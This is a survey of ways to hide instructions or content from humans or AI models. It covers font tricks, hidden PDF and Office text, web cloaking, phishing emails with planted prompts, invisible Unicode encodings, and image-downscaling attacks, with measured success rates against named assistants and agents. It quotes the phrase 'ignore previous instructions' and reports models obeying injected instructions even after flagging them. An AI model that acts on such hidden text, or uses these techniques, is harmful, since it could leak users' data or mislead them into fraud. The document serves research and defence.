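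The same trick can also hide text from the model while showing it to the person. LayerX, a browser-security company, built a web page whose code contained mostly video-game fan fiction and a block of apparent gibberish. A custom font turned the gibberish into readable instructions on the screen, while the page's styling hid the fan fiction. Anyone who followed the instructions would have given an attacker remote control of their computer. In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe, and none detected the danger.

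Criminals already use web pages to persuade people to run commands that infect their own devices, a method called ClickFix. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) points out that a careful visitor might first ask an assistant to check the command. If the assistant wrongly says it is safe, the visitor could become more likely to run it.

LayerX tested only one page, and only on assistants that read a page's code without rendering it. This is far too little to support its claim that the trick can compromise every AI system on the market. An assistant that examined a screenshot would at least have received the dangerous text. Of the companies LayerX contacted, only Microsoft fully addressed the problem. Google initially gave the report a high priority but closed it in January 2026, partly because the attack depended too much on persuading the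 user. Most of the others said such attacks were outside the scope of their security programmes.

### Detecting hidden instructions after conversion

Plain text extracted from a PDF does not show which words were white, tiny or off the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built their CrackedPDFs benchmark to test how much this loss affects software that looks for hidden instructions. It contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 computer-generated documents, including invoices, memos and worksheets. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. The rest are harmless, and many are matched variants of the files with instructions, so that a detector cannot succeed just by recognising traces left by the software that made the files.

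The main test used 2,919 files, of which 973 contained an instruction. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of those 973. A detector that also used information about the PDF's structure missed two, but it wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, or about 4%.

Detectors that used only a file's structure and ignored its words performed poorly. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discount that result because the model had learned to recognise phrases left by the software that made the files. Their best detector did poorly on some kinds of hiding that they had left out of its training. When an instruction was spread through the text as an acrostic, the detector rated the hostile file as more suspicious than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

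All the documents are artificial and one page long, and none comes from an attacker trying to evade the detector. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an assistant would obey the instructions.

### How Office files produce a different text

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed package of many smaller files, or parts. The main text may be in one part, the footer in another and the number formats in a third. Li calls the extractor's choice of parts *selection*, its use of display rules *interpretation* and its ordering of the text *serialisation*. An extractor that selects only the main body of a Word document leaves out the footer, even though it appears on every page. Serialisation is hardest for slides, because their files store the position of each text box but not which one to read first.

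Li's example of interpretation is an Excel cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000. The cell's style refers to a number format, stored in another part of the package, that makes Excel divide the number by 1,000 before displaying it. Of the seven spreadsheet extractors Li tested, only Apache Tika applied the format and returned the displayed amount.

In an honest budget, a heading would normally label the figures as thousands, and the stored number would be the true one. Without that heading, a manager may approve what looks like a thousand dollars while an assistant reports a million. Comparing the extracted text with the cell's stored value does not reveal the problem, because the two match.

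To find other differences, Li placed unique marker strings in the places where an Office file can hold text, which the paper calls channels, and checked which markers ten widely used extractors returned. In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees by default. Extractors included invisible text in 19 of these channels and dropped visible text in the other 12.

PowerPoint extractors mostly add text that isn't visible on the slides, such as speaker notes, hidden slides and text placed outside the slide. Word extractors mostly omit visible text, including headers, footnotes and text boxes. Excel extractors do both, for example by returning hidden rows and dropping the text in charts.

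The 31 channels exclude differences in how extractors present visible text. Li arranged four text boxes on a slide in two rows and moved some of them very slightly. A person would still read them as A B C D, but four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned them in another order. The reversed "Contractor indemnifies Client" slide relies on the same weakness.

Most of these features are common in honest files. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and footers in 56% of Word files. Hidden text appeared in 7% of Word files, and 7% of spreadsheets contained a number format that materially changed a value. A scanner that flagged every file with such features would flag most ordinary files, so Li's proposed defence, Prism, instead tries to reconstruct what a person would see.

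### Five attacks on assistants and coding agents

Li built five attacks from these differences, none of which gives the model an instruction:

- *Hidden claim*: a compliance report contains an invisible statement that the company has a security certificate.
- *Missing footer*: a pump manual states the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in a footer that some extractors skip.
- *Number format*: a spreadsheet shows $1,000 and stores 1,000,000.
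- *Slide order*: the extracted text reverses who must cover whose losses.
- *Split word*: a hidden "un" turns "authorized" into "unauthorized".

In October 2026, Li tried them on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are assistants that write and run programs to do their work. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded. Copilot means Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Copilot CLI is a coding agent from GitHub.

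| System | Number format | Hidden claim | Split word | Missing footer | Slide order | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (chat) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Antigravity (coding) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 22% |
| Claude (chat) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 80% |
| Claude Code (coding) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| ChatGPT (chat) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Codex (coding) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 82% |
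| Copilot (chat) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| Copilot CLI (coding) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 86% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The number-format attack was the most effective, misleading every system except Google's Antigravity in at least nine trials. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so these percentages could change with other files. The missing-footer result for chat assistants is harder to interpret than the others because Li only asked them to summarise the manual, and an assistant that had read the pressure limit might still have left it out.

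Products from the same company performed very differently. The attacks succeeded in 80% of trials with Claude's chat assistant but only 24% with Claude Code, and Google's two products differed even more. The coding agents' records help explain why. Copilot CLI and Codex generally relied on standard extraction tools, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and examined their parts. In one trial, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Skipping a single step could still cause a failure. Claude Code never applied the number format, and Antigravity never read the footer.

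In Li's experiment that changed only the extracted text, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 received either the output of markitdown, a popular extractor from Microsoft, or text from a clean version of the same document. Li left out the slide-order attack because its effect depends on the extractor. In the other four attacks, all three models gave the attacker's answer in every trial with the misleading text and the correct answer in every trial with the clean text. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items in the spreadsheet, but they added up because the extractor had ignored the number format for them as well.

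Li concludes that the route a file takes to the model matters more than the model itself. A further test in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, complicates this conclusion. The same five attacks misled Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every trial, GLM-5.3-max in 80% of trials and Grok-4.6-xhigh in none. All four models began with extracted text, but Grok also used a vision-language model to inspect the displayed document. GLM did so only for the pump manual, the one attack that did not mislead it. When an application leaves the method of inspection to the model, the choice of model can therefore determine whether it receives the document as a person would see it.

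## Hidden text on web pages, in emails and in invisible characters

Search marketers were putting white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago, as Walsh recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026). HTML, the language of web pages and most formatted emails, makes this easy because the same code can hold the words and the rules for displaying them. A browser applies the rules, but software that collects text for a language model often discards them.

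### What a browser leaves off the screen

A page's author can mark an element as not displayed, and the browser leaves it out of the layout. Honest sites routinely do this, for example with menus that appear only after a click. Other text is in the layout but invisible because it is one pixel high, transparent, the same colour as the background or underneath something else.

HTML also has places for text that isn't meant to appear on the page. Programmers leave notes for each other in comments. Metadata includes the description that a messaging app shows when someone shares a link, and structured data gives search engines facts such as a product's price. The server also sends *HTTP headers* before the page, which are short technical fields that the browser uses but does not display.

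The format in which the developer passes the page to the model determines which of these reach it. The table shows what usually happens, though extraction programs differ in the details.

| Where the text is | Plain text taken from the HTML | Full HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an element marked as not displayed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| On the page, but tiny, transparent or in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
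| Underneath another element | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In a comment | No | Yes | No | No |
| In metadata or structured data | No | Yes | No | No |

Headers reach the model only if the developer passes on the server's whole response. Plain text is the riskiest format for hidden page text because it keeps the words but drops the evidence that they were hidden. A model that receives the full HTML can detect that a paragraph is set not to display. A screenshot leaves out everything in the table, and it shows the letters a person would see on a page with a remapped font, like the one LayerX built.

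### Pages served only to agents

A server can also send an agent a different page from the one it sends people, a practice called *cloaking*. Each request carries information about the program that made it, such as its network address and the name it gives, and the server can use this to choose its reply. A publisher might use cloaking to stop AI companies from copying articles. A dishonest shop could show people its normal prices and shopping agents false ones.

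A screenshot does not reveal cloaking, because it accurately shows the page that the agent received. To detect cloaking, someone would have to open the same address in an ordinary browser and compare that page with the screenshot.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, describe cloaking against AI agents as a recent idea that few sites have adopted. They acknowledge that their survey of the web would miss it, because a site targeting only certain agents would send the survey's crawler a harmless page.

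### How common hidden instructions are

For that survey, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Articles and tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and checked whether the text was addressed to a machine.

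The reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because an operator who adds an instruction to a site's template or server settings can put it on thousands of pages at once. The true number is certainly higher, since the search could not find instructions in images, on pages behind a login or in unfamiliar wording, and it missed most of those in languages other than English.

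The team then added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The added cases give more examples of what people write, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team found them by searching for the phrases.

The researchers counted injections in headers, comments, metadata and structured data as invisible to people, because browsers never display these. That left 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements to check. In January 2026, the researchers opened those pages in an automated version of Chrome, waited 30 seconds for each to load and inspected the element that held the text. They counted an injection as hidden if, for example, its element was switched off or at most one pixel wide, or if another element covered it.

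Of the 4,608 injections, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. Most of the others had disappeared since the crawl. The hidden injections and those in text that browsers never display made up 87% of all the injections.

The test probably counted some readable text as hidden. It treated text as concealed by its colour if the contrast ratio, which compares the brightness of the letters and the background, was below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Mid-grey letters on a white page are readable but fall just short of that. The test also counted text outside the visible part of the window, some of which a visitor may be able to scroll to. Still, 70% of the injections were in places that no browser displays, so most would be invisible under any reasonable test.

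### Pranks, marketing and attacks

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some fall under more than one heading.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | A request for random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | A ban on reusing personal details or copyrighted text |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | A request that any AI include a certain word in its reply |
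| Unclear | 2,632 | An order to drop the current task and do another |
| Promotion | 1,521 | A request for a positive review |
| Stealing information | 13 | A request for the operator's instructions |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but many of these injections look like attempts to keep AI companies away. Site operators placed 78% of all the injections in the study. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data and do little else. Only 157 of the disruptive injections were meant to make the system run a command, such as one that deletes a database. These and the attempts to steal information make up about 1% of the total.

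Promotion is harder to judge, because a site that tells AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source on a subject is marketing itself, but a person who asks an assistant for neutral advice gets a biased answer. One such template accounted for 541 injections, all on the same host. Another 48 injections promoted job candidates to recruitment software.

A Google report from April 2026 describes a similar mixture. Its researchers also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, but had Gemini classify the matches before people reviewed them. They found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add useful context to summaries, and marketing text that seemed to come from an automated tool. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. The attempts to steal data or delete files were mostly crude, and the researchers thought many came from site owners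 running experiments or playing jokes.

Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a different injection, and gave every model each page in four formats. They read all 5,200 responses. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with full HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the page and 0.2% with the server's whole response. Small open models followed injections most often, in 8% of trials with plain text. Commercial models such as GPT followed 0.6% of injections across all formats.

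The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to clues that are lost in plain text, but there is another reason for the low rates with longer formats. Full HTML and whole responses were often too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable answer in 20% and 26% of those trials, respectively. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because converting a page to plain text removes its headers and usually its comments, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in that format.

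Models sometimes followed an injected instruction even when they identified it as suspicious. This happened in six trials, and in one of them the model switched to German as instructed.

These rates also depend on the quality of the injections. Almost all of them were blunt instructions to the model to abandon its task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. A filter could catch most of them by matching a few dozen phrases, but it would be much less useful against an attacker who wrote a new instruction for a particular assistant.

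### Hidden text in email

The same hiding methods work in email. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages. In October 2026, Barracuda reported a phishing campaign that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

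The visible part offered a password-protected attachment, which security software could not easily scan, and supplied the password so that the recipient could open it. The hidden part gave the attacker a second chance if the recipient ignored the email. When summarizing the inbox, the assistant might describe the email as genuine or urgent, and the recipient might then go back and open it.

Barracuda often found such instructions in HTML comments, in text that the email's styling made invisible, in base64 and in zero-width characters. In another example, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add a false "priority action" about changing a supplier's bank details to its summary. An employee who trusted the summary could have sent the next payment to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was or whether any assistant had obeyed the instructions.

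Much of the hidden text in phishing emails is meant to fool security scanners, not AI assistants. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million messages that contained large amounts of harmless hidden text. The text makes the email look legitimate to a scanner and contains no instructions for an assistant.

### How a character can carry data and show nothing

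In Unicode, the capital letter A is number 65, which programmers write in hexadecimal (base 16) as U+0041. Unicode also contains a block of *tag characters*, which its designers originally intended for marking the language of a text. The block mirrors the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation known as ASCII. To find a character's tag version, one adds the hexadecimal number E0000:

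U+0041 (A) + E0000 = U+E0041 (tag A).

Unicode has an invisible "tag" version of every ASCII letter, whose code is the letter's own code plus hexadecimal E0000. The tag version of "A" (U+0041), for example, is U+E0041. Most fonts draw nothing for these characters, so a whole sentence can be hidden between two visible words. A model that receives the text may get all of it, and many models have learned to read tag characters as ordinary letters. Security researchers call this *ASCII smuggling*.

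Tag characters still have one routine use, in flag emoji. The Welsh flag consists of a plain flag emoji, then tag characters that spell "gbwls", then an end marker. The flags of England and Scotland work the same way.

The largest known use of tag characters in email was to hide words from filters, not to give instructions to AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) had built a detector for these characters because it expected to find hidden instructions. The detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Nearly all the new ones were offers of business finance. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding" so that filters looking for those words would miss them. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in the messages it sampled. The tactic seems to have achieved little, since checks that did not depend on the tag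 characters flagged over 99% of the messages.

Attackers can also use *zero-width characters*, which affect how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. These characters don't correspond to letters, so the sender needs a code. In binary, the letter A is 01000001. If a zero-width space stands for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1, eight invisible characters represent the letter. This method takes eight times as many characters as tags do, but it can encode any data. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates it with Chinese characters and an emoji.

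*Variation selectors* choose between versions of the character before them, such as the plain and coloured forms of a heart. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, and software usually ignores any that do not apply. An attacker can therefore hide data in a long run of them attached to an ordinary emoji. Variation selectors can also be used without encoding any data. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) cites earlier work that used them in jailbreaks to change how the model split a request into tokens without changing how the request looked.

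### Reordered text, look-alikes and source code

Two 2021 papers by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues brought these weaknesses together. *Bad Characters* studied attacks that use invisible characters, look-alikes, reordering and deletion against language software such as translation systems and toxic-comment filters.

A *look-alike* is a character with the same shape as another, such as the Cyrillic а, which looks like the Latin a. A person reads a word containing it normally, but a search for the Latin spelling misses it. *Direction controls* are invisible characters that set whether text runs left to right or right to left, for documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. An attacker can use one to make the stored digits 15 appear as 51, so a person and a model read different payment terms. In a deletion attack, a control character such as a backspace removes the previous letter from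 the display but leaves it in the stored text.

The second paper, *Trojan Source*, applied direction controls to computer code. These controls can make part of a comment, which the computer ignores, look like a working instruction, or the reverse. A programmer who reviews the file may see a security check that the computer never runs. An AI model that receives the stored characters gets them in the same order as the computer, so in this case its input may be more accurate than what the programmer sees. This helps only if the model works out what the code does and reports the difference.

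Many coding agents read an instruction file in the project folder before they start work, and programmers often copy these files from one another. An attacker could hide instructions in such a file using tag characters, which are invisible in many editors. The agent would probably give these instructions more weight than text on a web page, because the file is supposed to contain its user's or operator's wishes.

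### What happened in recent tests

Graves tested how much a model's tools and prior instructions affect whether it follows invisible text. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. They gave 8,308 responses under several conditions, and a trial counted as a success only if the model gave the hidden answer alone.

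With no tools and no hint that hidden text was present, the models complied in at most 1.1% of trials. When they could run Python code, they complied in 0% to 11%. Rates were high only when the models' standing instructions also included information about the hidden characters. Claude Opus 4 then followed instructions encoded in tag characters in every trial, while GPT-5.2 followed those in zero-width characters in about 70% of trials and those in tag characters in almost none. The models that complied generally wrote a short program to decode the text.

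An attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot add to the standing instructions, so the lowest rates are the most relevant to ordinary documents. Graves points out that an attacker may have more influence when an agent uses outside tools whose descriptions the attacker wrote. A shared instruction file could give an attacker the same opportunity.

Newer models have since replaced the five in that test, and a later experiment shows that newer chatbots can follow instructions written in tag characters without help. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) presents a tool to help teachers catch students copying answers from a chatbot. The tool adds an invisible instruction to an assignment, and a chatbot that obeys it ends its answer with a fixed code. The researchers tried four assignments three times each on 13 configurations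 of models and services up to July 2026. Six configurations never produced the code, either because something had removed the characters or because the model did not act on them. The major hosted chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, were the most likely to comply.

This does not contradict Graves's low rates, because the task was much easier. The model only had to add something to its normal answer, whereas in the trivia test it had to abandon the visible question. The hidden text was also part of the user's own message, which models are trained to obey. Neither experiment tested whether a current assistant would follow a harmful instruction written in tag characters in a stranger's document.

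Results from the security company FireTail suggest that products differ in how they respond to hidden characters. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, tag characters worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tried instructions hidden in emojis. These worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. Claude did not follow the hidden instructions in either of FireTail's tests but did follow the hidden classroom instruction, so a refusal in one test does not prove that a service removes the characters.

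### Whose job it is to remove them

Google told FireTail that ASCII smuggling was not a security bug because it "can only result in social engineering", meaning that an attacker still has to deceive a person. FireTail's own example partly supports this. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the user but contains additional hidden text when Gemini reads it out. If the assistant only reads out a false title, the attack works only if the user believes it. But Google's argument is much weaker for an assistant that can send email or change a calendar, because it could act on a hidden instruction without the attacker having to deceive anyone.

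Google does treat prompt injection in general as a continuing threat. Gavish (2026), writing for its AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. The disagreement is about whether invisible characters should have their own fix.

Microsoft has accepted more of the responsibility. In 2024 the researcher behind Embrace The Red showed that Copilot could be made to hide a user's personal information in a link by writing it in tag characters. In *Microsoft Copilot*, the researcher recommended, among other things, that the product neither interpret nor display tag characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that year, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). In 2026 Microsoft advised other companies to remove or standardise invisible characters before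 either a spam filter or an AI system processes an email.

That leaves whoever operates the assistant to remove the invisible characters. Graves would prefer the model's maker to remove them when text is converted to tokens, which would protect every application built on the model. Publishing software could also remove them earlier, as WordPress appears to do with tag characters. But Aiersilan and colleagues report that the characters survive copying through Word, Google Docs, Slack and email, so an operator cannot assume someone else has already removed them.

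An operator also can't simply delete every invisible character, because some ordinary text depends on them. Several Indian scripts need zero-width joiners to display words correctly, and many emojis use them too. Removing every tag character would turn the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag.

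## Images whose content changes when they are resized

Services often shrink an image before the model receives it, and an attacker can prepare the image so that the smaller copy shows something the original doesn't seem to contain. The attack doesn't require any hidden text. Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), and Quiring, Klein and colleagues explained why it works in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020).

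### How one picture can contain another

Suppose a service shrinks an image from 8 by 8 pixels to 2 by 2. The simplest method, *nearest-neighbour* scaling, copies one pixel from each 4-by-4 block and ignores the rest, so only four of the 64 pixels determine the result. If an attacker turns those four pixels black in a white image, a person sees a white square with four black dots, while the model receives a solid black square.

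Reducing a photograph from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 copies 50,176 of its 802,816 pixels, or one sixteenth. The share is the same for larger images reduced by the same factor. An attacker who replaces only the copied pixels can put a complete second picture in the small copy and leave the rest of the photograph untouched. Quiring and colleagues show a cat hidden this way. The cat is invisible in the full-size photograph at a fourfold reduction, but at a reduction of 1.3 the attacker has to change so many pixels that it becomes visible.

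Engineers call the underlying effect *aliasing*. When samples are too far apart, they can fit more than one pattern. An image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, turns solid black if the software copies every fourth column, starting with a black one. To capture a repeating pattern reliably, the software has to sample it at least twice per repeat. The attacker adds detail too fine for the sampling to capture, chosen so that the samples form a new picture.

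### Weighted averages

Most resizing software blends neighbouring pixels instead of copying one. *Bilinear* scaling takes a weighted average of the closest pixels, and *bicubic* scaling usually averages a 4-by-4 block, with weights that follow a cubic curve. To control a pixel in the resized image, the attacker then has to control the weighted average of several original pixels.

Suppose an output pixel depends on two neighbouring pixels in the original image, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Both have a brightness of 200, on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white, and the attacker wants the output to be 50. Changing only the pixel with the 0.25 weight isn't enough, because its brightness would have to fall by 600. Setting the other pixel to 0 would work, since 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 200 = 50. But the smallest total change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers the first pixel by 180 and the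 second by 60.

A real image poses this problem for every output pixel at once. Let *S* be the picture a person should see, *T* the small picture the model should receive, and Δ the change to *S*. The attacker looks for the Δ that makes

‖Δ‖² as small as possible, while |scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*| ≤ ε at every pixel.

Here ε is the error the attacker will tolerate in the small picture, and every brightness must stay between 0 and 255. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem. Whether a person will notice the changes to the large picture depends mostly on how many of its pixels contribute to the small one.

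Quiring and colleagues calculate that if software reduces each side of an image by a factor β and averages over a window σ pixels wide, at most (σ/β)² of the original pixels affect the result. At a fourfold reduction, a bilinear window two pixels wide uses at most a quarter of the image, and a bicubic window four pixels wide can use all of it. At an eightfold reduction, these shares fall to one sixteenth and one quarter, so an attacker can often improve the disguise by sending a larger image.

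This works only if the window stays the same size however much the image is shrunk. OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, kept it fixed in the versions the researchers examined. Pillow, another library, widened it in proportion to the reduction for every method except nearest-neighbour, so the windows overlapped and every pixel counted. *Area scaling* also used every pixel, because it takes a plain average of each block.

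Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked them what they could see. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the images were shrunk by more than a factor of five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted them. The test used photographs of objects, so it is weaker evidence about a line of hidden text in a dark corner.

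### From image classifiers to AI assistants

The first targets were image classifiers, many of which accept images of only one small size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Xiao and colleagues made a picture that looked like a sheep at full size but like a wolf when shrunk. Baidu's image-recognition service labelled it a grey wolf with 94% confidence. They then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other subjects. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one a sheep or a goat, while Microsoft Azure's results were more mixed.

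In these attacks, the classifier correctly recognised the resized picture it received. The attacks did not exploit a weakness in the classifier, and a better one would have made the same mistake, perhaps with more confidence.

In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* used the method against AI assistants, hiding written instructions instead of animals. For bicubic scaling, the researchers chose pictures with large dark areas and altered them so that shrinking turned the background red and made black letters visible. The attack worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service.

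The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that programmers run from a command line. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that automates tasks across other applications. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the instructions in the small copy led Gemini to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

That leak also depended on Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI, which marked its tools as trusted, so the program ran every tool call without asking the user. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio previewed the full-size original instead of the resized version the model received, which could have falsely reassured a careful user. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users what the model receives, and asking for confirmation before sensitive tool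 calls.

The demonstrations show that the attack worked on real products, but Trail of Bits did not report how often it succeeded or how many attempts each image took.

### Why later success rates differ so much

Two later studies measured the risk and reached very different results. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding slight noise to a large picture, sending it to the model, and adjusting the noise according to the reply, for up to 50 rounds. One search method succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and another in 91, though the paper's abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%.

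There is good reason to doubt that these figures measure how often the model read hidden instructions. The success rates are identical to the rates at which the model gave an unintended answer, so a success need not mean that the model read anything. Zeeshan and Satti also did not test the altered pictures without resizing, and the noise might have confused the model at any size. They used only 20 pictures and one model. Their figures for computation are also inconsistent, because the less demanding search took an average of 23 rounds per success but only about 12 calls to the model, although the method calls the model in every round.

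They also did not ask people to look at the pictures, though they describe the changes as imperceptible. The average change was 7% to 8% of the full brightness range, but the largest was 22%. Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as a failure once the change passed about 18%, because they considered a change that large too visible.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create textured scenes, such as dense foliage or woven fabric, around the shapes of letters. At full size, the letters tend to disappear into the texture. Shrinking the picture blurs the texture, and the letters become visible.

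The team asked each model to describe the picture and any text in it, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then at a smaller size. A second model, which did not see the picture, checked the descriptions for the hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the instruction was missing from the first description and present in the second. The team fixed all 300 test pictures before showing them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, so they could not keep adjusting a picture until it worked.

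| Size after shrinking | Reduction per side | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Most of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from what they count as success. Zeeshan and Satti's method only has to change a model's answer, and it can query that model repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues' method has to make a particular instruction appear at one size and not at another, and it is tested on models that weren't used to make the picture. Even then, the high rate depends on a size that few services would use. OpenAI's "low" setting, for comparison, allows 512 by 512 pixels.

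Getting an agent to act on a hidden instruction is also much harder than getting it to read one. Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages that also contained buttons controlled by an attacker. Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 68% of runs, up from 37% in the baseline, and GPT-4o in 30%, up from 13%. But Gemini took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% of runs, compared with a baseline of 2.33%, and GPT-4o in only 3.67%, compared with 1.67%. With 300 pictures, that is five extra cases for Gemini and six for GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues reasonably describe this as evidence of some influence but not of reliable hijacking.

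Some scaling attacks may still work at ordinary sizes, despite the low rates there. All of Zhao and colleagues' pictures started at 512 pixels a side, so a larger final size also meant less shrinking. Someone using the pixel-by-pixel method can start with a much bigger picture, though this has become harder because newer models accept more detail. By the patch limit alone, Claude 4.7 and later models can take a square picture of about 1,930 pixels a side, so an attacker would need one of about 7,700 pixels a side to get a fourfold reduction per side. Trail of Bits expects phones and other small devices to be more exposed, because they more often force pictures into a fixed size.

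### Different pictures, identical input

Shrinking can also remove something a person sees clearly. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have a brightness of 100, and the software replaces them with their average. If an attacker changes them to 120 and 80, the average is still 100. A person could see a light stripe beside a dark one, but the model would receive plain grey.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, extended this idea to the resizing software of real vision-language models. They found that when bicubic resizing halves an image's dimensions, changing four neighbouring columns in the proportions 1, −3, 3, −1 has no effect on the result. Multiplied by 20, this pattern changes the columns by 20, −60, 60 and −20 brightness levels, enough to draw visible marks. In one pair of images, a person counts three marks in the first and two in the second,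 but the resized files are bit-for-bit identical.

No model can tell such a pair apart. If the correct answers differ, its average accuracy on the pair is exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer can't help, because the missing marks never reached it. The model would need a new view of the original, such as an enlarged section.

The researchers built 45 pairs of images for three open models, and in every pair the two images gave the model identical input. None of the 147 control attempts did, including pairs with equally strong patterns that were not designed to cancel. For 18 of the 45 pairs, the researchers could compare the scores behind the model's decision, and these were identical too.

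Whether a pair exists depends on the resizing method and the ratio. Any reduction of this type has patterns that cancel out, but for some reductions they would require larger brightness changes than a pixel allows. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 20 bicubic configurations of released models. They could build pairs for the 17 that reduced each side by a whole-number factor, such as two or three. They proved that their method could not work for the other three, which used ratios of 1.5 and 2.5. At 1.5, the pattern would have to change some pixels by more than five billion brightness levels, but a pixel can change by at most 255.

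Lanczos scaling, which uses a more complex weighted average, allowed no such pairs at ratios of two or three but did at six and eight. Area scaling, which resists the older attack, allowed them at every whole-number ratio tested. A method that keeps an attacker's hidden picture out of the small copy may therefore still let the attacker hide from the model content that a person can see.

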